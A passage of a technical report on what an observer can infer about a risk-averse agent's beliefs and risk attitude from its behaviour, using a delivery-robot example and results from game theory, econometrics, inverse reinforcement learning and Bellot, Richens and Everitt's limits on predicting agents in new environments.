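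Superstitions that make an untried policy look good are easier to correct, because someone will eventually try the policy and find out. According to Fudenberg and Levine, very patient players experiment enough to learn what happens one step away from their usual path, but their false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away can persist. A robot that occasionally tried the side street would learn how long it takes, but might still be wrong about the alleys behind the square. Fudenberg and Levine add that learners that have no explicit beliefs and track only the rewards of each action can end up in much the same position.

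*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to players who dislike not knowing the odds (ambiguity aversion). In its main example, restated here with payoffs as losses and one value filled in, a player can stop and lose 2.9 for certain, or can call heads or tails against an opponent from a large population. This guessing game has a low-stakes version, in which the player loses 2 for a correct call and 3 for a wrong one, and a high-stakes version, in which the losses are 0 and 4. Half of the opponents pick heads, so the average losses are 2.5 and 2 respectively.

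A player who doesn't mind ambiguity ends up in the high-stakes game, because whatever the player believes about the opponents, one of the two calls has an average loss of 2 or less. A player who judges everything by its worst case and has always stopped has learned nothing about the opponents. They might all pick heads or all pick tails, so either call might lose 3 in the low-stakes game and 4 in the high-stakes game, and the player keeps stopping. A moderately averse player can get stuck in the low-stakes game, having learned that its average loss is 2.5 but not what the loss would be in the high-stakes game.

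Battigalli and colleagues proved that, if players observe their own payoffs, greater ambiguity aversion can only add to the patterns of play that persist. Experience has removed the uncertainty about the familiar strategy, so its value doesn't depend on the player's attitude to ambiguity. Untried strategies look worse to a more ambiguity-averse player.

Risk aversion at a low α differs in one respect, because it also worsens the rating of a familiar option whose losses vary. A robot used to a risky bridge may abandon it if its α falls. The result still holds when the familiar option has a fixed loss, as the detour does, because lowering α leaves the detour at 22 minutes and can only make the side street look worse.

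### How bad luck becomes a lasting belief

A few unlucky trips can give the robot a false belief even if it didn't start with one. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how this follows from learning to repeat whatever has worked. The learner returns to options that looked better than they are and so corrects those errors, but it avoids options that looked worse than they are, so those errors remain.

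Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even if the learner only reduces its visits. To apply one of his examples to the robot, suppose a new street takes as long as the usual route on average, with normally distributed times and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The robot tries it twice. If those two trips average less than the usual time, the robot makes ten more trips, and otherwise it makes only one more. It then averages all its trips, so the first two make up two-thirds of the estimate after a bad start but only one-sixth after a good one. Over many such robots, the estimate is about 0.7 minutes too high on average, and 58% of the robots overestimate the time. The bias fades if the robots continue to sample the street, but a robot whose training ends early keeps it.

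A tail-minimising robot is more vulnerable, because a single bad trip can make up the whole tail it evaluates. Suppose the simplified bridge is blocked 5% of the time, the detour takes 40 minutes, and the robot makes ten trial crossings and takes the frequency of blocks it observes as the true probability. With the correct belief, a robot at α = 0.1 would rate the bridge at 30 minutes and cross. But it has a 40% chance of meeting at least one block in the ten trials, and it then puts the probability of a block at 10% or more, rates the bridge at 60 minutes and never returns. A risk-neutral robot would need seven blocks in ten crossings to give up on the bridge. In the other 60% of cases, the tail-minimising robot sees no blocks and underestimates the danger, but it keeps crossing and can correct its estimate.

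Gagne and Dayan (2021) simulated a related effect in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. Their learner chose repeatedly between a familiar option and one it had little information about, and the familiar option stopped giving rewards. The risk-neutral version switched on trial 10. Versions that applied CVaR to their own uncertainty, at levels of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. When Gagne and Dayan fitted a model without risk aversion to choices simulated in this way, the fit accounted for the delay through slow learning and a habit of repeating earlier choices.

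The opposite mistake is also possible. Denrell and March argue that the hot stove effect makes learners look averse to risk and novelty when they are not. A robot that avoids a bridge may be cautious and have accurate beliefs, or it may be risk-neutral but too pessimistic about the bridge because of bad outcomes early in training.

Engineers can design training to prevent this. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) had their agent explore using optimistic return distributions, made by moving some of the probability from the bad tail to the good one. In simulations, the agent found policies with a good CVaR much faster than earlier methods. An agent trained like this may know the bridge well and avoid it for good reason, but someone who watches only the finished agent can't tell whether its belief about the bridge is accurate.

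### One tail for each state, or one for the whole trip

So far the robots have been per-step agents, which rank actions by CVaR afresh in each state. A whole-trip agent instead minimises the CVaR of the entire trip, measured from the start. A per-step agent and a whole-trip agent with the same beliefs and the same α can behave identically in every visited state.

This example adapts one by Gagne and Dayan. At the depot, the robot can take a safe road, with a certain delay of 10 minutes, or a fast road. The fast road has no delay 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the robot arrives at a junction, where it must choose between a certain delay of 20 minutes and a gamble with a 90% chance of a 10-minute delay and a 10% chance of a 40-minute delay. Let α be 0.1.

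| Agent | Rating of the certain delay | Rating of the gamble | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 20 | 40 | certain delay |
| Whole-trip | 20 | 13 | gamble |

The per-step agent looks at the worst tenth of what can happen from the junction onwards, which for the gamble is the 40-minute delay. For the whole-trip agent, the worst tenth of trips are exactly those that go through the junction, so all of the gamble's outcomes fall in that tail and only their average matters. At the depot, the per-step agent rates the fast road at 20 minutes and the whole-trip agent rates it at 13. Both take the safe road every day, so neither reaches the junction. If the city closes the safe road, both switch to the fast one, and on one trip in ten an observer would see them choose differently at the junction.

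Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula explains why the whole-trip agent's caution changes. The agent in effect sets a threshold c at the start, then tries to keep the average overrun beyond c low. Once its losses pass c, every further minute adds the same amount to the overrun, so the agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral. While its losses are well below c, it ignores moderate losses and responds only to extreme ones that could still take it over the threshold. In the example, c can be zero, so any delay passes it. Gagne and Dayan describe this change as α going from 0.1 at the depot to 1 at the junction.

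The same split appeared in a simulated grid with a lava pit along the bottom. The agent started in the top left corner. Reaching the goal on the right gave a reward of 3, quitting on the left gave −2, and falling into the lava gave −15. Moves could slip downwards, and moves to the right slipped twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, both agents headed for the goal from the top row. When a slip took them lower, the per-step agent turned back to quit, while the whole-trip agent carried on towards the goal even right beside the lava. The whole-trip agent's action depends on where it started as well as where it is now. If it had started in the bottom row with the same α, it too would have tried to quit.

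Good luck has the reverse effect. In another simulation in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan's whole-trip agent took a risky route at the start, survived it, and then kept farther from the pit. An observer who fitted a single α to its early moves would underestimate its later caution.

A third kind of agent makes the ambiguity worse. It applies CVaR to its later CVaR ratings instead of to the distribution of losses, so its caution compounds. Suppose a disaster requires three mishaps in a row, each with a 10% chance. The disaster happens once in a thousand trips, but at α = 0.1 each mishap fills the worst tenth of outcomes at its step, so the agent treats the disaster as certain. In the grid with the start at the top left, this agent quit at once. Moghimi and Ku point out that a per-step agent doesn't necessarily minimise this compounded risk either,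 so we can't tell which rule an agent follows just from what its designers wanted to minimise.

### Would the simplest explanation do?

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The observer could likewise attribute to the robot the simplest belief and risk attitude that fit its choices, then use them to predict what it will do in the square.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the closely related problem of splitting a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Some absurd pairs need a program hardly longer than the one for the observed policy itself. In one, the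 planner follows that policy whatever the rewards are, and the reward is always zero. In another, the planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and the reward is for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Any sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, which leads to the same actions.

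If the observer doesn't insist that the robot is grounded, beliefs can also explain any policy. One short explanation is that the robot expects a disaster whenever it departs from the policy, which makes the policy optimal at every α.

The argument has a gap, because even if short absurd explanations exist, the sensible one might still be the shortest way of generating the behaviour. Physicists do well by preferring simple laws, even though one could also explain the history of the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. But physicists can test a simple law on new cases. Here the new case is the square, and the observer wants a prediction before the robot gets there.

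Armstrong and Mindermann also assumed that their observer knows the whole policy and could predict every action, so only the explanation was in doubt. But the robot's observer doesn't know the policy at the square, and simplicity can favor different explanations there. "A street I haven't driven takes as long as the average street" and "a street I haven't driven is closed" are both short rules, and both can fit a robot that stays on its detour. Which is shorter depends on the language the observer writes them in, as program length generally does.

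Coherence rules out even less. In the opening example, both beliefs about the square are complete and consistent, and the robot's behavior is optimal under either. Coherence constrains beliefs about the square only if the observer also assumes something that links it to visited places, such as that traffic is equally heavy on all side streets.

Game theorists have used assumptions of this kind to narrow the concept of self-confirming equilibrium. The basic concept requires only that beliefs fit what players observe, while a stricter version also requires players to draw conclusions from what they know of one another's payoffs (Fudenberg and Kamada 2015). In the investment example, an agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would stay without a monopoly, and would change its policy. Fudenberg and Levine also mention the economist Michael Woodford's suggestion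 that a government might instead expect the worst of policies it hasn't tried, in which case the agency would keep the monopolies.

Both assumptions are easy to state and fit everything the agency has done so far. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues similarly that, when inferring what an agent wants, a short added assumption can be enough to pick out a reasonable answer where simplicity alone can't. To choose between such assumptions, the observer needs to know how training shaped the robot's expectations of unfamiliar streets. The robot would make the same choices at the fork in either case, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's outputs or the robot's behaviour in other new places.

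## What would the data have to cover for beliefs and risk attitude to be pinned down?

To predict which way the robot will turn in the square, an observer could also watch it in the rest of the city, where the streets carry different risks. Identification theory, which developed in statistics and econometrics, is the study of what unlimited data of a given kind would determine. If two beliefs both fit unlimited data of one kind, the observer needs a different kind of data to tell them apart.

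### Overlap, range and bounds

An observer can compare actions in a situation only if each action has a positive probability of occurring there, a condition called *overlap* or positivity. If the robot has never turned left in the rain, the observer can't learn from its logs how long a left turn in the rain takes, however many years the logs cover.

Data on an action the agent rarely takes can be nearly as uninformative as no data. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies where leading players aim their serves. Pete Sampras aimed his opening serve at Andre Agassi's body in only eight of the recorded games, and he won all eight. The raw estimate of his chance of winning such a game is therefore 100%, with a standard error of zero. The paper attributes this to luck, and its model, which pools all of Sampras's serves to Agassi, gives 84%.

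The data also need to cover a wide enough range of detours. To find out exactly how the robot rates the bridge, the observer has to vary the detour's length until the robot switches routes. If every detour takes between 20 and 25 minutes and the robot always takes them, the observer learns only that it rates the bridge at 25 minutes or more. For a fleet of robots with different ratings, the data need what econometricians call large support, which here means detours ranging from short enough that every robot takes them to long enough that none does.

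When coverage falls short, the data may still narrow the answer, which is called partial identification. If only one value fits, the data *point-identify* the quantity. The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that, when several values fit, researchers should report the whole set instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. For example, suppose the observer sees 80% of the robot's trips, and the robot takes the detour on three quarters of those. Its overall share of detours is then between 60% and 80%, depending on what it does on the other trips. More days of the same record make the end points more precise but don't bring them closer together.

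All the beliefs in a set can still lead to the same prediction. If the bridge never takes more than 60 minutes, a robot that minimises CVaR will prefer it to a 70-minute detour, whatever its α and whatever it believes about blockages.

### Cutting down the risk envelope

Singh and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea of a shrinking set. It applies to an agent that rates each action by its worst average loss over a risk envelope, the set of distributions from the dual form of CVaR. The observer knows which disturbances can occur, such as ice on the road, and the loss each would cause under each action. The observer doesn't know the envelope, so at the start every distribution over the disturbances might belong to it.

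Suppose the action is a speed, which the robot can adjust freely. Each observed speed then removes some distributions:

1. The robot chose the speed with the lowest rating, so going slightly faster or slower would not have helped. It follows that some distribution in the envelope gives the worst average loss at that speed and also makes the average loss flat there.
2. The observer doesn't know which distribution that is, but can search all those that make the average loss flat at the observed speed. Let τ be the largest average loss among them. The robot's own rating is at most τ.
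3. No distribution in the envelope can give an average loss above the robot's rating. The observer therefore removes every distribution whose average loss at the observed speed is above τ.

Each observed choice eliminates the distributions on one side of a flat boundary, leaving those on the other side, a region called a half-space. The algorithm keeps only the distributions that lie in all of these half-spaces. The resulting set always contains the true envelope.

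For a worked example, suppose a street's ideal speed is 10 km/h when it is dry and 4 km/h when it is icy, and the loss is the square of the gap between the actual and the ideal speed. With only two disturbances, the envelope is a range of probabilities of ice. The observer sees the robot drive at 8.8 km/h. If v is the probability of ice, the average loss at speed u is

(1 − v)(u − 10)² + v(u − 4)².

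At 8.8 km/h, the average loss is flat with respect to speed only if the probability of ice, v, is 0.2, and it then equals 5.76. The loss at that speed is 1.44 on a dry street and 23.04 on an icy one, so any higher probability of ice would raise the average loss above 5.76. The observer therefore removes those higher probabilities.

The robot's choice of speed doesn't determine the lower end of the range. At the speed it picks, ice is the worse outcome, so only the highest probability of ice in the envelope affects its choice. A robot whose envelope runs from 0 to 0.2 drives at 8.8 km/h, and so does a risk-neutral robot whose envelope contains only 0.2. To tell them apart, the observer needs a street where dry weather is worse. For example, dry days on a market street might bring crowds that add a fixed loss of 50 at any speed. There, the robot with the wide envelope drives at 10 km/h and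 the risk-neutral one at 8.8 km/h. The risk-neutral robot's choice rules out every probability below 0.2.

Singh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated system with ten state variables, five controls and three disturbances that each changed how the system responded. After about 20 sampled states, the estimated envelope nearly matched the true one. The error in predicting the simulated expert's actions on 30 test cases had fallen sharply after about 10 states. Prediction needed fewer samples because an error in the envelope doesn't affect the prediction unless it changes the chosen action.

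Their convergence theorem is likewise about actions. It concerns a region S of the state space, and it proves that in the limit the estimated envelope gives exactly the agent's action at every state in S, under these conditions:

- S is convex and compact, and the demonstrations are dense in it, which means that they come arbitrarily close to every state in S.
- Every demonstrated action is optimal for the agent, and the observer knows all the costs.
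- The cost under each disturbance is strictly convex in the control, so that its graph curves upwards everywhere, and it varies continuously with the state.
- The cost under each disturbance has bounded level sets, meaning that the controls that keep it below any given amount don't run off to infinity.

The theorem covers only states in S, and it doesn't guarantee that the estimated envelope matches the true one. If S contains ordinary streets with ideal dry speeds from 8 to 12 km/h, infinitely many demonstrations leave the estimate at 0 to 0.2, even for the risk-neutral robot. The estimate gives the right speed on every street in S, but on the market street it predicts 10 km/h for a robot that would drive at 8.8 km/h.

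A choice between a bridge and a detour has no control that can be adjusted gradually, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Singh and colleagues left non-convex costs as an open problem, although the estimate still contains the true envelope for them. They also extended the method to unknown costs, assuming the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The choices then constrain only the products of the probabilities and the feature weights. In a test with three features and 200 demonstrations, the recovered weights clustered near the true ones, but there is no guarantee that the probabilities and weights can be determined separately.

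Even the exact envelope may not determine the agent's belief and α. At the simplified bridge, the robots with α = 0.25 and α = 0.5 had the same envelope but different beliefs.

### A danger that never cost anything

Now add a third disturbance to the street example: the customer cancels the order while the robot is on its way. On the streets in the data, a cancelled trip has a loss of zero at any speed. The cut from the observed 8.8 km/h becomes

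1.44 v(dry) + 23.04 v(icy) + 0 · v(cancelled) ≤ 5.76.

The distribution that makes cancellation certain has an average loss of 0, so the cut doesn't rule it out. Its average loss is also 0 for every other cut from such streets. If costs are never negative, none of those cuts can rule it out either, because τ is an average of non-negative numbers and can't fall below 0. The unused disturbance also weakens the bound on ice. A distribution with 25% ice and 75% cancellation has an average loss of exactly 5.76 and isn't ruled out, although the limit on ice was 20% when there were only two disturbances.

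Suppose the robot actually believes that the street is dry on 97% of trips and icy on 2%, and that customers cancel the remaining 1%. At α = 0.1, its envelope caps the probability of ice at 0.2 and of cancellation at 0.1, and it drives at 8.8 km/h, as observed. Then the company moves it to a district where a cancellation costs 60 and the other two conditions cost nothing. The robot would accept a certain loss of up to 6 to avoid this risk. The fitted agent's envelope still allows cancellation with probability 1, so the observer would predict that the robot would accept a loss of up to 60, ten times the true limit.

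A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the robot would drive the old streets in exactly the same way whether its envelope included a distribution in which cancellation is certain or ruled cancellation out. That distribution has zero loss on those streets, so it is never the worst case there and including it changes none of the robot's ratings. (The convergence theorem doesn't apply to this example, since a loss that is zero at every speed isn't strictly convex.) The robot's driving on the old streets is consistent with any rating of the new risk from 0 to 60, and the fitted agent's 60 is only the upper end. To narrow this range, the observer needs at least one choice in which a cancellation would have caused the robot a loss.

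### What economists can recover from sequences of choices

Economists have faced the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, with people who plan ahead, such as students choosing courses or workers deciding when to retire. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the economists' methods with inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learning term for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. Most models in both fields assume that the agent maximises an average, so they leave out the difficulties that come from the tail.

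The survey first compares the number of unknowns with the amount of data. In a city with ten states and two actions in each, a complete record of how often the robot picks each action contains ten free numbers, one for each state. The robot's beliefs about transitions contain 180, because each of the twenty state-action pairs needs nine free probabilities. Even if the losses and α were known exactly, there would be far more unknowns than observed numbers.

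These models get extra information from noise. They assume that each option receives a small random bonus each time, which the agent sees and the observer doesn't. With the usual distribution for the bonuses, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values, measured in units of the noise. If the robot takes the detour 73% of the time and the side street 27%, the detour is better by about one unit. The observer learns how strong the preference is without changing the detour. The noise also creates overlap, because every action has some chance of occurring. If a robot without noise never takes the side street in a thousand days, the observer learns only that the probability of taking it is probably below 0.3%, so under the same formula the detour would be better by at least 5.8 units.

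*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows how much remains undetermined even when the economist knows that the agent's beliefs are correct. If the economist fixes in advance how much the agent discounts the future, the distribution of the noise, and the agent's present and future preferences for one reference action, then exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. Under any other choice of those three things, another set of utilities fits equally well. Knowing that one action ends the process, or that everything ends on a known date, doesn't resolve this. The economist can estimate the discount factor, however, if the agent behaves differently in two situations that differ in what is likely to follow but not in the current value of an action, because only the agent's concern for the future can explain the difference in behavior.

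Magnac and Thesmar also ask how people could come to hold correct beliefs. If everyone in a given situation did the same thing, nobody could learn what follows the other actions. To avoid this, they assume that the noise is independent from one period to the next, given the observed state and action. People in the same visible situation then choose differently for reasons unrelated to what happens next, and each can learn from the others. A single robot that always takes the detour doesn't satisfy this assumption, but a fleet of robots that share their logs might.

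Two loss functions that fit equally well can give different predictions once the environment changes. For example, the risk-neutral robot believes the simplified bridge is blocked 20% of the time. A loss function with a 60-minute penalty for a block gives the bridge a rating of 12. A loss function with a 12-minute penalty for driving onto the bridge, and none for a block, gives the same rating and the same choices. If the robot learns that the bridge is now blocked half the time, the rating rises to 30 under the first loss function but stays at 12 under the second. With a 20-minute detour available, the robot takes the detour under the first and crosses the bridge under the second. Rawat and Rust describe the general result that behaviour in one environment is consistent with a whole family of such rewards.

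The survey describes several results that would narrow the family of explanations that fit the agent's behavior. Observing the agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough can identify the rewards up to a constant. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits, so they need no further data. But the survey also cites a proof that matching how often an expert visits each state-action pair determines values only for the pairs the expert visits.

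### When the observer knows the losses

Many economists assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities and then infer what people want. An engineer who wrote the robot's loss function can instead start from that function and infer the robot's beliefs. Tennis allows a similar approach because a server wants to win the game. Anderson and colleagues could therefore set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and estimate the players' beliefs about how each serve would turn out, including the chance that the ball lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does.

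Knowing the reward wasn't enough by itself. The model has three serve directions and 324 states, which combine the score with the directions of the two previous first serves. Estimating everything freely would have taken 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. A simpler formula cut this to 44 for the unrestricted description of play and 33 for the models in which the server optimises.

The estimated beliefs also depended on how far ahead the player was assumed to plan. Rafael Nadal won 78.6% of the games in which he served to Roger Federer. His estimated beliefs imply that he would win 80.7% if we assume he planned only to win the current point, but 64.1% if we assume he planned for the whole game. The whole-game model generally fitted the players worse, so in this case the data could help to choose between the two assumptions. Each fit had to match both the serves and the results of the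 points, so the estimated "beliefs" are a compromise between what explains the player's choices and what really happened.

Tennis is also a favourable case because a game has only two outcomes, so an expected-utility maximiser will try to maximise the chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. This isn't true of a tail-minimising agent. At α = 0.1, a server who loses at least a tenth of games with any serve would rate all serves as a certain loss and have no preference among them, so its serves would reveal nothing about its beliefs.

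Other studies use only partial knowledge of beliefs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by An, Hu and Xiao, who assume that payoffs and transition probabilities don't change over time. As a known end date approaches, the agent's choices change while its beliefs about transitions stay the same, so each remaining period provides another equation for the same unknowns. With no end date, they must assume that the agent's beliefs about one of the state variables are correct. In games between firms, if one variable satisfies an exclusion restriction, consistent estimates of a player's beliefs at two values of that variable are enough to recover the rest of the belief function and the payoffs. One application found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming they were unbiased would have made competition look less important than it was.

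Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, makes no assumption about where an agent's errors come from. An observer who sees choices from a rich variety of menus, and what happened after each choice, can recover the incorrect beliefs of an expected-utility maximiser. But in a sequence of choices, some menus never come up after some histories. For example, a robot chooses between left and right at the square only if it has entered the side street. Duraj fills such gaps with choices made after other histories that reveal the same private information about the agent. To use this method for the square, the observer would need a visited route that leads to the same choice.

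### Measuring coverage by degrees

Overlap is a yes-or-no condition, while real logs cover some places well and others badly. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a fixed set of logs without further trials, use a graded measure called *concentrability*. For a policy π and logs with distribution μ, one common version is

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a),

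where d(s, a) is the share of time that π spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of the logs with that state and action. If the logs come from π itself, C is 1. If π ever does something that the logs don't contain, C is infinite.

Suppose 1% of the logged decisions come from the market street, and a new delivery round would put the robot there 20% of the time. The ratio for that street is 20. If no other ratio is higher, a forecast of the robot's losses that is off by 1 minute on average in the logs will be off by at most 20 minutes on average in the new round. The error gets that large only if the forecast's errors are concentrated on the market street. Some guarantees require a finite C for every policy the agent might follow, while others require it only for the policy of interest, a condition that is much easier to satisfy.

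The data need better coverage when the agent minimises tail risk. The worst tenth of trips can contain all the forecast's errors, so at α = 0.1 the error in a CVaR can be ten times the average error, or 200 minutes in this example. In general, the factor of C becomes C/α. The dual form gives the same result, because the opponent who picks the worst case can make a rare route up to 1/α times as likely as the robot believes.

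C also depends on how the observer divides the world into states. If every street is a separate state, a single new street makes C infinite. If the observer instead groups streets by length and traffic, the new street may belong to a group that the logs cover well, which would make C finite. This grouping assumes that streets in the same group are alike.

### What a formula can buy

Functional-form assumptions serve the same purpose more openly. The observer chooses a formula, fits it to the visited states and applies it to the others. In the cancellation example, suppose the observer assumes that the robot minimises CVaR and that its beliefs match the true frequencies of 2% ice and 1% cancellations. The speed of 8.8 km/h implies a weight of 0.2 on ice, so α must be 0.1. Cancellation then gets a weight of 0.1, and the rating of the new risk is 6. Without the formula, the rating could be anything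 from 0 to 60.

A different formula would have fitted equally well. Suppose the robot instead gives the worst outcomes, with total probability p, a weight of p^0.41. This is also a coherent risk measure, and it also gives a 2% chance of ice a weight of 0.2 and leads to a speed of 8.8 km/h, to the nearest tenth. But it rates the 1% risk of a cancellation at 9, while CVaR at α = 0.1 rates it at 6. If the probability of a cancellation rose to 30%, the new formula would rate the risk at 37 and CVaR would rate it at the full 60. Data from the old streets can't determine which formula is right.

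Assumptions about functional form can also make up for data that cover only a limited range. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (Bunting, 2023) shows how to recover the whole distribution of hidden types in a population from observations that vary only within such a range. For example, the distribution could describe how much taxi drivers differ in the value they put on extra earnings. The proof assumes a known discount factor and noise distribution, payoffs that are linear in the observed variables, a reference action with a payoff of zero, and transition probabilities that are the same for all types. The transition probabilities must also be *analytic* in some of the observed variables. An analytic function has a convergent power series around every point, so its values on a short interval determine its values everywhere else.

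CVaR lacks this kind of smoothness. At α = 0.1, the robot rates a one-hour delay with probability p as equivalent to 600p minutes if p is at most 0.1, and 60 minutes if p is higher. An observer who saw only probabilities between 2% and 8% would find a straight line. If they extended it to 30%, they would predict that the robot would accept a 180-minute detour to avoid the possible delay, when it would accept at most 60 minutes.

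Where there are more observations than parameters, the observer can test a formula on the visited states, but the tests can't detect every error. Many models assume the value of one reference action in every state. Rawat and Rust point out that if this value is wrong, the model can still fit all observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what happens after a change. Bunting also cites a result that the payoff chosen for the reference action can alter such predictions. An observer with a good fit on the old streets should therefore try several formulas that fit equally well, and treat the spread of their predictions for the square as the minimum uncertainty.

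## Can an agent with a model of the world be predicted in a new environment?

An observer can assume that the agent knows what each of its actions leads to in its training environment, instead of choosing a formula for its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives what an observer can predict from this assumption once the environment changes. The assumption limits what the agent might expect, but often not enough to rule out even one action.

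### A model made of mechanisms

Bellot and colleagues describe both the environment and the agent's idea of it with a *structural causal model*. Each observed variable, such as the weather or the number of people on the bridge, is a function of other observed variables and of hidden ones. All the randomness comes from the hidden variables, which have a probability distribution. No variable may influence itself, even indirectly.

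Each function represents a mechanism, so the model also covers *interventions*, which replace one function with a fixed value and leave the others unchanged. If rain keeps people off the bridge and the city then bans pedestrians, the model sets the number of people to zero whatever the weather and leaves the chance of rain unchanged. Records of how often rain and an empty bridge occur together can't support this prediction, because they don't show which causes which.

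In these terms, an agent is grounded if, for every action it could take, its model gives the observed variables the same joint distribution as the real training environment. The model's mechanisms may still be wrong, as long as they produce the right distributions. The observer also knows these distributions, because it has unlimited data in which every action sometimes occurs. Grounding is a demanding assumption for a tail-minimising agent. For example, a robot that gave up on the bridge after one unlucky trial isn't grounded, because it is wrong about an action it no longer takes.

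The *preference gap* of action A over action B is how much better the agent expects A to do in the new environment, measured as B's expected loss minus A's in the agent's model. (Bellot and colleagues use a utility between 0 and 1, which gives the same gap if the loss is 1 minus the utility.) An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action because some alternative has a positive gap over it in every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one.

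### The same records, opposite choices

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which this report calls the tablet and the injection. Each patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1. Patients also fall into five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. In training, the AI learns exactly how often each treatment works at each blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to 1.

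Two models fit the training data perfectly. We can call them the pro-injection model and the pro-tablet model, after the treatment each favours once the drug has fixed the blood pressure:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works at the usual pressure | What works at pressure 1, pro-injection model | What works at pressure 1, pro-tablet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | injection | injection | injection |
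| 2 | 0 | injection | neither | tablet |
| 3 | 0 | tablet | injection | tablet |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | injection | tablet |

In the pro-injection model, the tablet works for 20% of patients on the drug and the injection for 80%. In the pro-tablet model, the tablet works for 80% and the injection for 40%. An AI that minimises its average loss therefore makes opposite choices under the two models, although it behaves identically in training under both.

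The models differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose pressure would be 0 without the drug. No such patient had a pressure of 1 in training, so these are unvisited states. We can't safely predict that the agent will choose the injection for them, even though it worked for every training patient with a pressure of 1 and the tablet worked for only half. A hidden trait could have caused both the training patients' pressure of 1 and their good response to the injection, and the drug doesn't give anyone that trait.

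### How far the data narrow the answer

Theorem 1 gives the exact limits for an intervention that sets some variables to known values z. The agent knows about the intervention and sees some context c, such as a patient's age. For each action, let P(z) be the share of training cases that already had the values z, let P(c, z) be the share that had both z and the context, and let m be the average loss in those P(c, z) cases multiplied by P(c, z). The agent's expected loss in the new environment then lies between

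m / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)) and (m + 1 − P(z)) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)).

The quantity 1 − P(z) is the share of cases in which the agent never saw what happens at z. At the lower limit, all of these cases end up in context c with a loss of 0, and at the upper limit they all end up there with a loss of 1. The observer can rule out an action exactly when its lower limit is above another action's upper limit. For cases where the observer can't rule out any action, Bellot and colleagues show how to construct models that fit the data but differ in which action is better.

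In the medical example the AI sees no context, so both denominators are 1. In 20% of all training cases, the pressure was 1 and the tablet failed. In another 60%, the pressure was 0. The tablet's expected loss is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8. The injection never failed at a pressure of 1, so its expected loss is between 0 and 0.6. The gap of the injection over the tablet could be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the gap of the tablet over the injection as low as 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable. Without any data, both gaps could be as low as −1.

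With more coverage, the observer could rule out the tablet. Suppose the treatments kept the same failure rates at a pressure of 1, but a larger share p of patients had that pressure naturally. The tablet's loss would be at least 0.5p and the injection's at most 1 − p, so the tablet would have the higher loss whenever p was above two-thirds.

Theorem 2 covers an agent grounded in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the variables that the new intervention will fix. The observer can calculate limits from each environment and use the tightest ones for each action. For example, suppose a new drug fixes both blood pressure and heart rate, and 10% of the original patients had both values naturally. Each treatment's range is then 0.9 wide. If the agent is also grounded in a hospital where pacemakers fix the heart rate, and 40% of the patients there have the blood pressure that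 the drug would produce, the range shrinks to 0.6.

If the observer knows that a mechanism will change but not how, the training data rule out nothing in any context, and the gap between any two actions can be as low as −1 (Theorem 3). For example, if the medical AI thought a new hospital treated only patients of type 3, it would expect the tablet always to work and the injection never to work. If it thought the hospital treated only patients of type 1, it would expect the reverse.

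Theorem 4 adds data on the context variables in the new environment, which are often easy to get. A hospital can measure the blood pressure of its new patients before it treats any of them. In the paper's example, 90% of an older population has a pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, for reasons nobody knows. For patients with a pressure of 1, the gap of the injection over the tablet is then at least

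1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ −0.56,

where 0.4 is the share of all training cases in which the pressure was 1 and the injection worked, and 0.2 is the share in which it was 1 and the tablet failed. The limit for the tablet over the injection stays at −1. If the 90% rose to 100%, the limits would become −0.4 and −0.8, as with the drug. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 4 gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so an agent that fails it may still be predictable.

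### If the agent minimises a tail

All four theorems assume the agent minimises an average. The calculations under this heading extend the example to CVaR and don't come from the paper.

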